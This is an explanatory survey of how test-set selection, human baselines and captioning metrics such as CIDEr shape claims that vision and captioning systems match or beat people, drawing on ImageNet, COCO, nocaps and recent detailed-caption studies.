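# Benchmark images and probing images: how the choice of test set shapes claims that vision systems match or beat human perception

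## What a score on a set of images can and cannot say

Computer vision is the part of computer science that uses machines to get information from pictures, such as which object a photograph shows, whose face it is, or what is happening in a scene. Researchers measure progress mostly with benchmark images, a fixed public collection of pictures with correct answers on which anyone can run a system and report a single score. Since about 2011, they have repeatedly reported scores that equal or exceed people's on the same pictures, and have concluded from this that machines match or beat human vision at the task. Other researchers have tested similar systems on pictures chosen to find failures, and have often found that people did much better. Both results can be correct, because a score depends on the pictures as well as the system.

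### Training, testing and the human baseline

The developers of a recognition system usually start with one large collection of labelled pictures and divide it at random into a training set and a test set. They adjust the system's internal settings until its answers on the training set mostly agree with the labels. They don't use the test set for this training. The system's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

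A human baseline is the score that particular people reached on a test under stated conditions, and it depends a good deal on those conditions. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues asked people to name household objects in photographs. Twelve participants in a laboratory, given ten seconds per picture, got nearly all of them right. Online workers, given the same time and a larger sample of the pictures, scored about ten percentage points lower, probably because they were more distracted. A system with an accuracy of 95% would have scored below the first group and above the second.

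A claim that a vision system "matches" people usually means that their accuracies are close, and "beats" means that the system's is higher. Both words compare averages, so two observers with equal scores may still fail on quite different images. Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that on a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends up to one percentage point either way.

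Because the images are divided at random, test images resemble training images in every respect, including accidental ones, and a system can score well by relying on these accidental similarities. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that gives the right answer on the test set without the ability that the testers want to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had been using position. The original test could not reveal this, since a rule based on position and a rule based on shape give identical answers on those images.

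The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that found pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

Current multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input, are mostly tested on a benchmark without having been trained on its training set, so accidents of layout help them less. Their shortcuts tend to lie in the wording of the questions. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes statistical shortcuts, which a model has to learn from many examples, from semantic shortcuts, where the content of a single question gives the answer away. It treats semantic shortcuts as the main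 risk for these models.

### Showcase, benchmark and probing images

Showcase images are examples that a system's makers pick to show what it can do. A reader can tell from them that the system succeeded at least once, but not how often it succeeds. The same limit applies to a single failure that a critic passes around. Testing a system on benchmark images does give a success rate, but only for images of that kind.

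Researchers use probing images to find out whether and how a system fails. There are several overlapping ways to get them. Most of the examples below come from Geirhos and colleagues.

- Rare natural photographs show ordinary objects in unusual positions or places. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in their own homes, with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint.
- Model-based selection keeps only the items that one or more existing models get wrong. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that several leading models of the time consistently misclassified.
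- Altered pictures start from a normal test image and degrade or change it. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to standard test images.
- Adversarial images contain patterns or changes that someone has computed to make a given model answer wrongly. One example is an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty.
- Scenes that contradict expectation put a familiar thing where it does not belong, such as a cow on a beach.
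- Paired images differ in one respect only, for example the same object before and after a rotation, so that the tester can trace a changed answer to the rotation.

If nearly every cow in a system's training pictures stands on grass, the system can label most of them correctly by recognising the grass. Testers therefore use pictures such as a cow on a beach, because only a picture without grass can show whether the system recognises the cow itself.

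### Why photographs from the web lean towards the typical

Most benchmark images began as photographs on the internet and went through several rounds of selection before they reached a test set. Photographers make the first selection by pointing the camera at the thing they want to show, so the object is almost always in the middle. The survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014) treats this centre bias as the most common distortion that picture-taking habits introduce into a dataset. Search engines then narrow the selection, since a keyword search returns only particular types of picture. Torralba and Efros noted in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that nearly all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had their handles on the right.

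Annotators then filter the images. The best documented case is ImageNet, the collection of more than a million photographs behind the 2015 claim that a network had beaten people. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's builders queried several search engines with each category's name, then showed the results in grids to online workers, who ticked every picture that contained the object. The builders kept only pictures with a "convincing majority" of ticks. Pictures that few workers tick are likely to be confusing or mislabelled, so this rule removes difficult views along with errors. Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick consensus procedure will be heavily biased against hard examples, and estimate that nearly 90% of performance on current benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people.

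Many ImageNet images have wrong or debatable labels because the workers judged one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other categories were. More than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues examined contain objects from two or more ImageNet categories, although only one label counts as correct. The filter does remove images whose objects are hard to see, and a comparison with human vision ought to include that kind of difficulty.

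In an early demonstration of this problem, Torralba and Efros trained simple classifiers on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 popular image collections and had them guess which collection a new picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the guesses should have been right about 8% of the time, but the best classifier reached 39%. When they repeated the test on five collections with the pictures cropped to show only cars, the classifier still reached 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One collection favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars.

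They trained systems on one collection to find pictures with cars, then tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how reliably a system ranks pictures with a car above pictures without, fell from 53.4% on the home collection to 27.5% on the others. They concede that the weak methods of 2011 may be partly to blame. But they add that if a collection defines "car" as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognize the side view of a family sedan as a car.

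Modern networks can still identify which collection an image came from, even when the collections are much larger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested this with three web collections of between 12 million and a billion images. A modern network named the correct source 84.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4% on the same task. On a benchmark, that gap of almost 40 points would usually be read as evidence of superhuman vision.

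Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, looked for the cue behind this result. The three collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and resizing a picture to the standard input size leaves faint traces. The researchers generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in only one of the collections, and fed them to three networks trained on the game. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to that collection. Networks trained on the resizing traces alone, with the picture subtracted, did better than networks trained on the pictures. When the researchers used a program with no information about the pictures' sources to sort them into three groups by content, the groups matched the true sources only 47% of the time.

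It is still unclear how much of the networks' advantage comes from these traces. A classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, which suggests either that the collections differ somewhat in what they show or that some traces survive in the features. The case is still a useful warning, because the networks scored higher than the experts in large part for reasons unrelated to seeing what was in the picture.

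### Two observers, many possible scores

A comparison can mislead even when neither the model nor the people rely on shortcuts. In an invented example, a model labels 98% of easy images and 50% of hard ones correctly, while people label 95% of the easy images and 90% of the hard ones correctly. If *h* is the share of hard images in the test set, the model scores 98 − 48*h* percent and people score 95 − 5*h* percent.

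| Hard images in the test set | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 94.75% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 74.0% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The two scores are equal when 3 = 43*h*, that is, when about 7% of the images are hard. The model leads only when the share is smaller than that, and people lead by 18.5 points when half the images are hard. The model and the people are the same in every row, so a score depends on the image population as well as the observer. A claim that the model is better than people is therefore incomplete unless it names the population.

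None of the rows is the true one. Torralba and Efros point out that talking about an unbiased picture of the visual world means little unless we say who is looking and for what purpose. A program that sorts holiday photographs may process few hard images, while a driver-assistance camera at night will capture many, and mistakes on those hard images do the most harm.

Small, unintended changes in the mixture change real scores too. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and found that accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of networks. The best network fell from 83% to 72%. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracies nearly matched the original ones. They remark that claims of human-level performance should be read with this sensitivity in mind.

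Part of the drop in accuracy came from a statistical bias in how the new pictures were chosen. The team had tried to keep the difficulty equal by matching new pictures to old ones on the share of annotators who ticked them, but with only about ten annotators per picture, that share is a noisy measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged ones that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair ones will land heads every time and pass as rigged. Similarly, some difficult new pictures happened to get more ticks than a larger group of annotators would have given them, so they were matched to easier old ones. When 40 annotators looked at each picture, they ticked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias left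 only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

The networks kept almost the same order on the rebuilt test set, which is reassuring for comparisons between networks but much less help in comparing them with people. The order stays the same under a new mixture of images when every observer's accuracy falls at a similar rate. In the invented example, the order reverses because the model's accuracy falls almost ten times as fast as people's.

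### Probing sets are selected too

A probing set is harder than a benchmark but no more neutral, because somebody chose its images too, usually to challenge a particular system. If a tester keeps only the pictures that one model gets wrong, that model will score zero on the resulting set, however good it is, and people will almost certainly do better. Keeping only the pictures that people get wrong could produce the opposite result. Torralba and Efros warned in 2011 that using existing algorithms to find difficult examples produces a dataset biased against those algorithms.

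Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter out the easy items from language tests, where the logic is the same as for image tests. On one test, in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The score of the model used as the filter fell more than the others' scores, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed more often about the remaining items, so some of the models' apparent errors reflected disagreement about the right answer.

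Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good test is one on which most current models struggle, because time is limited and most conceivable tests are uninteresting. That seems right for finding out how a system goes wrong. But a score on pictures selected for difficulty doesn't show how often the system goes wrong on unselected pictures, and comparing that score with human performance requires testing people on the same pictures rather than using a human baseline from an easier set.

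Probing sets can also overstate a machine's ability. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a multimodal model detects that a picture lacks the information needed to answer a question. The makers of one test produced the unanswerable cases by masking parts of pictures, which left visible marks. A simple classifier given the pictures but not the questions separated answerable from unanswerable cases perfectly, so a model could pass the test just by detecting the marks.

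## Image captioning: from the demonstrations of 2014 to claims of human parity

Image captioning means writing a sentence or paragraph that describes a picture. Captions are harder to score than labels because a picture has many correct descriptions. Researchers either compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same picture, or ask people which of two captions is better. Machines reached the human score for wording in 2014, but they were still far behind in 2015 when people judged the captions. The first large study to find them level with humans in such judgments appeared in 2025.

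### The systems of 2014 and their example pictures

In November 2014 Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues at Google published *Show and Tell*, which describes a captioning system made of two neural networks. The first, the image encoder, had already learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Its last hidden layer turns a picture into a long list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. The second network, the sentence generator, takes this list and writes the caption one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the picture and the words it has already written. A special stop word ends the sentence.

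During training the system sees pictures with captions that people wrote, and adjusts its settings to make those captions as probable as possible. For a picture *I* and a caption *S* made of the words *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, it maximises

log *p*(*S* | *I*) = Σₜ log *p*(*S*ₜ | *I*, *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁).

The sum scores each word separately, and a generator can get much of that score with little information from the picture. After "a man riding a wave on a", the next word in a caption is nearly always "surfboard". The generator also receives the picture only once, before the first word. Results got worse when the team fed the picture in again at every step, because the network could then fit noise in the images more easily.

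To caption a new picture, the system looks for a sentence with a high overall probability. It can't try every sentence, so at each step it extends each of the 20 most probable unfinished sentences by a word and keeps the 20 most probable results. Researchers call this beam search.

In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014) at Stanford wanted a system that could describe both a whole picture and its parts. An object detector picked out 19 regions of each picture. The system compared these regions, and the whole picture, with each word of a caption, then scored the picture and caption together by matching every word to its best-fitting region and adding up the match scores. It learned to score true pairs higher than mismatched ones. This let it match the words "tabby cat is leaning" to the part of a picture with the cat, although nobody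 had marked the cat. Karpathy and Fei-Fei then used the matched regions and phrases to train a sentence generator much like Google's.

John Markoff reported on both systems in the *New York Times* that month, writing that such software sometimes even mimicked human levels of understanding. The Google system had captioned one of the article's photographs, of people in a park, "a group of young people playing a game of frisbee", which is close to what a person had written. Vinyals and colleagues singled out the same kind of success in their paper because the frisbee is small and easy to miss.

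These were showcase images, but the Google team was fairly open about the system's failures. Its paper shows captions in four groups, from those raters found free of errors to those they found unrelated to the picture. In a follow-up paper, *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) compared an improved version of the system with the original. They drew 20 pictures at random, printed the ones they found most interesting, and reported that the caption had improved in all but one case.

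### Why stock phrases fit ordinary photographs

Both systems learned from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection that became the standard benchmark for captions. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), COCO's builders found the pictures by searching the photo site Flickr for pairs drawn from 80 object categories and for various types of scene. Online workers then wrote five captions for each picture. Their instructions were to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, proper names, what a person in the picture might be saying, and what might have happened before or after. The training set has 413,915 captions for 82,783 pictures.

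Many pictures in an image-captioning dataset resemble each other, and one sentence can accurately describe hundreds of them. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their system's first-choice captions appeared word for word in the training set. They thought this unsurprising, because the training set was small and the system could easily reuse sentences from it.

In *Language Models for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft compared several systems with people on 20,244 test pictures. They built one system with an encoder and a generator, like Google's, and also tested one that first predicts which words are likely to occur in a caption and then arranges them into a sentence.

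| Source of the captions | Different captions, as a share of pictures | Captions already in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| Word detector and sentence builder | 47.0% | 30.0% |
| Encoder and generator | 33.1% | 60.3% |
| Copying from similar pictures | 36.6% | 100% |

A system can reuse a caption and still be correct. Devlin and colleagues cite "A close up of a plate of food", which fits any such photograph, as typical of the generic captions that the systems kept producing. But a person describing the same photographs would usually write a different sentence for each.

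The last row of the table comes from a program that reuses existing captions, described by Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*. For each test picture, the program finds the most similar training pictures, typically 50 to 200, and collects all their captions. It then picks the caption whose wording is most like that of the others, ignoring outliers. The researchers call this the consensus caption, and chose the method because a sentence that describes many similar pictures will probably describe the new one too.

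BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts how many of a caption's word sequences also occur in the human captions. Copying scored 26.0 on this measure, and the encoder and generator scored 25.7. Copying did this well mostly because the program looked for a consensus among captions. When it took a random caption from the single most similar picture, it scored 11.2.

Devlin and colleagues explain the appeal of generic captions as a trade-off between risk and reward. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red, but a much worse one if the car is blue. A system that cannot reliably identify the colour does better on average by leaving it out. The consensus caption therefore becomes vaguer when the similar pictures vary a lot.

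The copying program and the word-detector system had looked equal on the whole test set, but their ranking also depended on how similar the pictures were to the training set. On the 20% of test pictures most similar to it, copying scored 33.2 and the word detector 29.9. On the 20% least similar, copying scored 18.4 and the word detector 20.9.

Human judges did rate the two systems differently. They compared each machine caption with a human one for the same picture, and found the copied caption at least as good in 27.6% of cases and the word detector's in 34.0%.

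### How CIDEr scores a caption

Most later claims about captioning are based on CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), a metric that Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. It compares a candidate caption with several human-written reference captions in four steps.

1. Break the candidate and each reference into all their sequences of one, two, three and four words.
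2. Give each sequence a weight. The weight is the sequence's share of all sequences in its caption, multiplied by the logarithm of *N*/*d*, where *N* is the number of pictures in the collection and *d* the number whose references contain the sequence. Rare sequences get high weights, and a sequence that occurs for every picture gets zero.
3. For each sequence length, treat the weights in a caption as a vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector and each reference's. The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the captions share no weighted sequence.
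4. Average the cosines over the references, and then over the four lengths.

An invented example shows how a bland caption can outscore a precise one. Suppose a picture in a collection of 1,000 shows a heron wading. The words "a" and "in" occur in the references for every picture, so their weight is zero. "Bird", "standing" and "water" each occur in the references for 100 pictures, which gives them a weight of 1 with base-10 logarithms. "Heron" and "wading" each occur for 10 pictures and get a weight of 2. If only single words are counted, two correct captions score as follows against three references.

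| Reference caption | "A bird in water" | "A heron wading in water" |
|---|---|---|
| "A bird standing in water" | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| "A bird in water" | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| "A heron in water" | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.39 |

In the last comparison, the precise caption has weights of 2 for "heron", 2 for "wading" and 1 for "water", and the reference has 2 for "heron" and 1 for "water". The products add up to 5, the vectors have lengths of 3 and about 2.24, and 5 divided by 6.71 is 0.75. The rarity weights raise the score for a precise word that the reference also uses, but they increase the penalty for one it doesn't use. Even "a heron in water" would average only 0.52. The bland caption also scores higher on sequences of three and four words, because the precise one has none in common with any reference.

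In practice, CIDEr's rarity weights help somewhat. Devlin and colleagues thought the consensus captions they chose with CIDEr were more descriptive than those they chose with BLEU. But both metrics give higher scores to captions that resemble what most people would say, and a system trained on half a million captions has plenty of examples to learn that from.

The COCO evaluation server uses a variant of CIDEr called CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues designed it to stop systems from raising their scores by repeating words that are likely to be correct. It limits the credit for repetition and penalises captions whose length differs from that of the references. It also multiplies the result by 10, so a caption identical to every reference would score 10.

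To get a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption for each test picture and scored it as if a machine had written it. These human captions averaged 0.854 against five reference captions and 0.910 against 40. (Many papers multiply these figures by 100.) The averages are far below the maximum of 10 because two people rarely describe a picture in the same words. The human score measures how predictable a person's wording is, so a machine can exceed it by writing more predictably than a person does.

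Chen and colleagues also offer a simple model of this. Let *p* be the probability that a person mentions something visible in the picture. It is high for "elephant", since people nearly always mention an elephant and have no other common word for it, and low for an adjective such as "bright". If *p* is 0.1 and a person uses the word correctly, the chance that none of five reference writers used it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 40 references the chance falls to about 1.5%, which is one reason COCO's builders collected 40 captions for 5,000 of the test pictures.

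Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr by showing online workers three sentences and asking which of two was more similar to the third. The workers were not told that the sentences described images, so this evidence did not rest on judgements about pictures either. With 48 references, CIDEr agreed with the workers on 84% of pairs, better than any other metric tried. But it was the weakest of four metrics on pairs with one human and one machine sentence, which are the pairs that matter for a claim that machines match people. There it agreed with the workers in 92.1% of cases, against 96.4% for METEOR, which also accepts synonyms. Vedantam and colleagues also warn that the descriptions people like best are often not the most human-like.

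### The 2015 challenge

In 2014, Google's captioning system scored 85.5 on COCO by the CIDEr metric, and people scored 85.4. By BLEU, the system scored 27.7 and people 21.7. Vinyals and colleagues, who built the system, did not claim that it matched people, because human raters still preferred captions written by people. On a scale from 1 (unrelated to the picture) to 4 (no errors), the system's captions for another collection, Flickr8k, averaged 2.37 and people's averaged 3.89. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that the field needed better metrics.

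In spring 2015 COCO's organisers held a competition that used both kinds of scoring. Teams could submit captions to the server at most five times, to limit tuning to the test set. The top five entries had CIDEr scores of 0.943, 0.931, 0.917, 0.912 and 0.886 against five reference captions. The copying program tied the fifth entry, and people came eighth with 0.854. With 40 references, people came sixth on CIDEr. They came third on METEOR and 13th out of 16 on BLEU, so their rank depended heavily on the metric.

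The organisers then asked people to judge the 15 most promising entries and a set of human captions. *SPICE* (2016), a paper on another caption metric, notes that the judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Google and a Microsoft Research team shared first place.

| Judgement by people | Google | Microsoft Research | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
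| As good as or better than a human caption | 27.3% | 26.8% | 63.8% |
| Passed as written by a person | 31.7% | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Average correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Average amount of detail, 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 3.43 |

Human captions equalled or beat another person's caption only 63.8% of the time, which is the baseline for Google's 27.3%. The machines came closest to human performance on correctness, as one would expect of systems that tend to produce safe sentences.

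Google's team chose the width of the beam search in its winning entry by CIDEr score and found that keeping three unfinished sentences worked better than keeping 20. A narrower search finds less probable sentences, so it should have done worse if more probable sentences were better ones. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had overfitted its training set or that its training target did not match human judgement. The narrower search also cut the share of captions copied from the training data from 80% to 60%.

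### Wrong captions as anecdotes and as rates

The best-known failure of these systems comes from the Google paper itself, in which a road sign covered in stickers received the caption "a refrigerator filled with lots of food and drinks". The paper uses the picture to illustrate the worst grade, for captions that raters found unrelated to the image. It is only one chosen example, but it suggests how the system fails. The encoder probably represented the patchwork of small coloured shapes much like the inside of a full refrigerator, and the generator turned that representation into a fluent sentence with no sign of uncertainty.

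In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues ran news photographs through captioning software that Karpathy had released. One photograph shows a passenger plane in the middle of a crash, and the software described an airplane parked on the tarmac at an airport. Lake and colleagues argue that the network found the main objects but missed the physical forces, the people's states of mind and the causes of what was happening. The three captions they print are anecdotal evidence, from pictures that critics chose. The comparison is also a little unfair, since COCO's instructions had told the people writing its captions to leave out what might have happened before and after the scene. A system trained on those captions had little chance to learn about causes, and testing it on COCO could not have revealed the gap.

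Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd behaviour of neural networks, tested captioning and tagging systems on sheep. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Shane, 2018) showed a landscape that Microsoft's Azure service had captioned and tagged as containing sheep, although she zoomed in and found none. The systems found sheep easily in fields and on mountainsides but mislabelled them in unusual places, according to her article as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. They labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, orange sheep as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

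Shane reports examples rather than a success rate, so these too are anecdotes. They are more informative than a single odd caption because she varied the background, the sheep's colour and whether there were any sheep, and the errors followed the pattern expected if the systems used green hills as a shortcut for identifying sheep. Her examples don't show how strongly the systems relied on the background, or how many other sheep in unusual places they labelled correctly.

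Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues turned the invented sheep into a measurable quantity in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). Their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), uses the 80 object categories that COCO's annotators had marked in every picture. A program looks for these objects and their synonyms in each machine caption, then checks whether the annotations or the human captions for that picture mention them. It computes two rates:

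- the number of invented objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned;
- the number of captions with at least one invented object divided by the number of all captions.

If a system writes 100 captions that mention 200 objects in total, and 12 of those objects, spread over 10 captions, are not in the pictures, its CHAIR rates are 6% of objects and 10% of captions. CHAIR measures these failures on ordinary benchmark photographs, not on strange pictures selected to provoke them. It does not count invented objects outside its 80 categories, or wrong colours, numbers and actions.

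Rohrbach and colleagues found that the systems with the best scores on the standard metrics did not always invent the fewest objects. Systems that invented more objects tended to make errors that the wording of typical captions would explain, such as adding an object that people usually mention in similar scenes. This fits how CIDEr works. A caption that adds a table under a plate of food loses few points if most references mention a table, and gains points if the table is there but hard to see.

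### Microsoft's claim of human parity on nocaps

By 2018 the best systems had passed a CIDEr score of 1.0 on COCO, well above the human 0.85, and the benchmark could no longer show where people were better. Devlin and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that researchers test captioning systems on pictures unlike those in the training set. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) built such a test, *nocaps*, short for "novel object captioning at scale". Its 15,100 pictures come from Open Images, a collection where annotators had marked 600 kinds of object. COCO's captions rarely or never mention nearly 400 of these, such as accordions and dolphins.

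The team also chose more complicated scenes. It left out pictures with only one kind of object, which make up 20% of COCO, and kept every picture with more than six kinds. Systems could learn to write captions only from COCO, but could learn to recognise the new objects from the 1.7 million annotated training pictures in Open Images. This was meant to separate recognising an object from describing it, since a person who learns the name of a new object can describe it immediately. The team believed nocaps was then the only captioning benchmark on which people still beat the best systems by automatic metrics.

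Eleven online workers captioned each picture. The team picked one of the eleven captions at random as the human baseline and used the other ten as references. In early trials, workers could not always name the objects, and one described a red panda as a brown rodent. The team therefore showed all workers the correct object names as keywords, including those whose captions became the baseline. Systems were not allowed to use these labels on the test set.

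In October 2020 Microsoft announced that a new system could describe images as well as people do. Hu, Yin and colleagues describe the system in *VIVO* (2020), whose subtitle claims that it surpasses human performance in novel object captioning. They first trained it on pictures with object tags but no sentences, then on COCO's captions. On the nocaps test set it scored about 87 on CIDEr (multiplied by 100), and the human captions scored about 85. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles captions that people wrote for the same picture, without judges looking at the picture. "Parity" therefore meant that the system's captions resembled those of ten people slightly more than an eleventh person's did.

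Nocaps divides its pictures by whether they show only objects familiar from COCO, only novel ones, or both. VIVO led people by about 89 to 81 on the pictures with only familiar objects, but people led by about 92 to 80 on those with only novel objects, which were furthest from VIVO's caption training. VIVO came out ahead overall because most of the benchmark's pictures belong to the other two groups, even though the benchmark is a test of novel objects. VIVO also trailed people on SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions rather than their word sequences.

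A year later, *NOC-REK* (2022) printed examples in which a stronger Microsoft system, combining VIVO's training method with a newer image encoder, left the novel object out of the caption altogether. These are again showcase images, this time from a competitor who wanted to show an improvement. The paper also notes that VIVO-style training covers all the objects in nocaps, so the system had already learned to recognise the objects that were new to its captions.

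The keywords complicate the comparison because they helped both sides. They helped the human writers name red pandas and gondolas, so people without them would probably have scored lower, and the machine worked without them. But they also encouraged the reference writers to use the vocabulary of Open Images, which the machine had studied. VIVO was a real advance in naming objects that no training caption mentioned. The evidence that it described pictures as well as people do was much weaker, because it rested on the kind of metric on which machines had already outscored people in 2015, even though judges preferred the human captions by a wide margin.

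### Detailed captions since 2025

Current multimodal models write paragraphs about a picture, which the old metrics can't score. CIDEr-D's length penalty multiplies each comparison by exp(−*d*²/72), where *d* is the difference in word count. A caption 20 words longer than the reference keeps about 0.4% of its score, however accurate it is. Researchers have therefore gone back to asking people which caption they prefer.

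*CapArena* (2025) is the main study of this kind that compares machines with people. It collected judgements on more than 6,000 pairs of detailed captions from 14 models and from human writers. It concluded that the leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, had reached or surpassed human level for the first time, while open-source models lagged behind. This is much better evidence than a CIDEr score, because the judges compared descriptions of actual pictures and the human captions were detailed too. However, the pictures mostly show everyday life, and the paper notes that artwork and medical images are missing. The models tested are also old by now.

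Work from 2026 supports the view that people like long machine captions, although little of it repeats the comparison with careful human writers. For *MONET* (2026), a collection of pictures for training image generators, annotators compared captions for 5,000 images. They could answer that both captions were good or that neither was, and their instructions warned that long captions may sound detailed but contain invented content. Even so, they rated the longer captions from Google's Gemini and the open model InternVL3-8B higher than the pictures' original captions. The original captions are a weak human baseline, because people who post pictures online often write something other than a full description.

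People's preferences between machine captions depend on style as well as accuracy. The October 2026 paper *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* reports a blind test in which five volunteers each chose the best of three machine captions for 100 pictures. Captions from a model trained with a new method called PAGER won 77.8% of the 500 votes. The volunteers praised their fuller coverage and their transitions, but also noticed some formulaic phrasing. On a separate set of pictures, the PAGER model's captions averaged 412 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 257 for the model it started from. The votes alone don't separate the effect of coverage from that of smoother writing.

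Current models no longer need to copy whole sentences from a training set, but they still use stock phrasing, and each has habits of wording that identify it. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to guess, from a caption's text alone, which of four multimodal models had written it. It was right 99.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. These habits are also a problem for blind tests, since a judge who has seen many captions from one model may recognise its style and know that no person wrote the text.

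Some researchers replace human judges with multimodal models, which are cheaper. *CapArena* found that these models agreed with people better than the older metrics did, and used them to build an automatic version of its test. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that multimodal judges favour some models over others, so a ranking from a single judge may partly reflect that judge's bias. Claims of human parity based on such judges need to be checked by people, just as claims based on CIDEr did.

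The most specific comparison with human writers comes from *RubiCap* (2026), which introduces another training method for detailed captions. In blind pairwise comparisons, expert annotators preferred RubiCap's captions to those of larger models, partly because a larger model wrote long captions full of nested bullet points, which the annotators found hard to read as descriptions. The RubiCap models also named particular things that the expert-written captions did not, such as the model of a machine gun or the brand behind a logo. The human writers were careless with capital letters but counted objects more precisely. A wrong count is one word in a long paragraph, so it may not change which caption a judge prefers, but a test that asks for the number of objects would mark it wrong.

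## The 2015 claim that a network beat people on ImageNet

Labels are simpler to score than captions because each answer is either right or wrong. The best-known claim that machines had overtaken people at vision rests on this kind of score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that its system got 4.94% of the ImageNet test pictures wrong, compared with 5.1% for a person. The human figure came from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures. When other researchers later tested more people and corrected the labels, they found that people were well ahead of the networks of 2015. For everyday objects, people kept that lead for several more years.

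### The challenge and its scoring

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million photographs, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. From 2010, ImageNet's builders ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of these concepts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition, whose labels range from "hook" and "water bottle" to "restaurant" and "killer whale". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the labels with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has had about 120 breeds ever since.

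The organisers collected the pictures the same way as for the rest of ImageNet, finding them with search engines and having online workers check them. They added a broader word to some searches ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The number of votes a picture needed depended on the label, because workers agree faster on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. When the organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3%.

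Since 2012 the competition has used about 1.28 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers keep the test labels secret and score entries on their own server. The validation labels are public, so most later studies use the validation pictures as their test set.

Each picture has one official label, even if it shows several things on the list of categories, such as a desk, a laptop and a mouse. The organisers therefore let a system make five guesses per picture and count it as correct if any guess matches the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong. This rule is sometimes too lenient. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that the list has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a system that can recognise a turtle but not its species can guess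 all five and always be marked correct.

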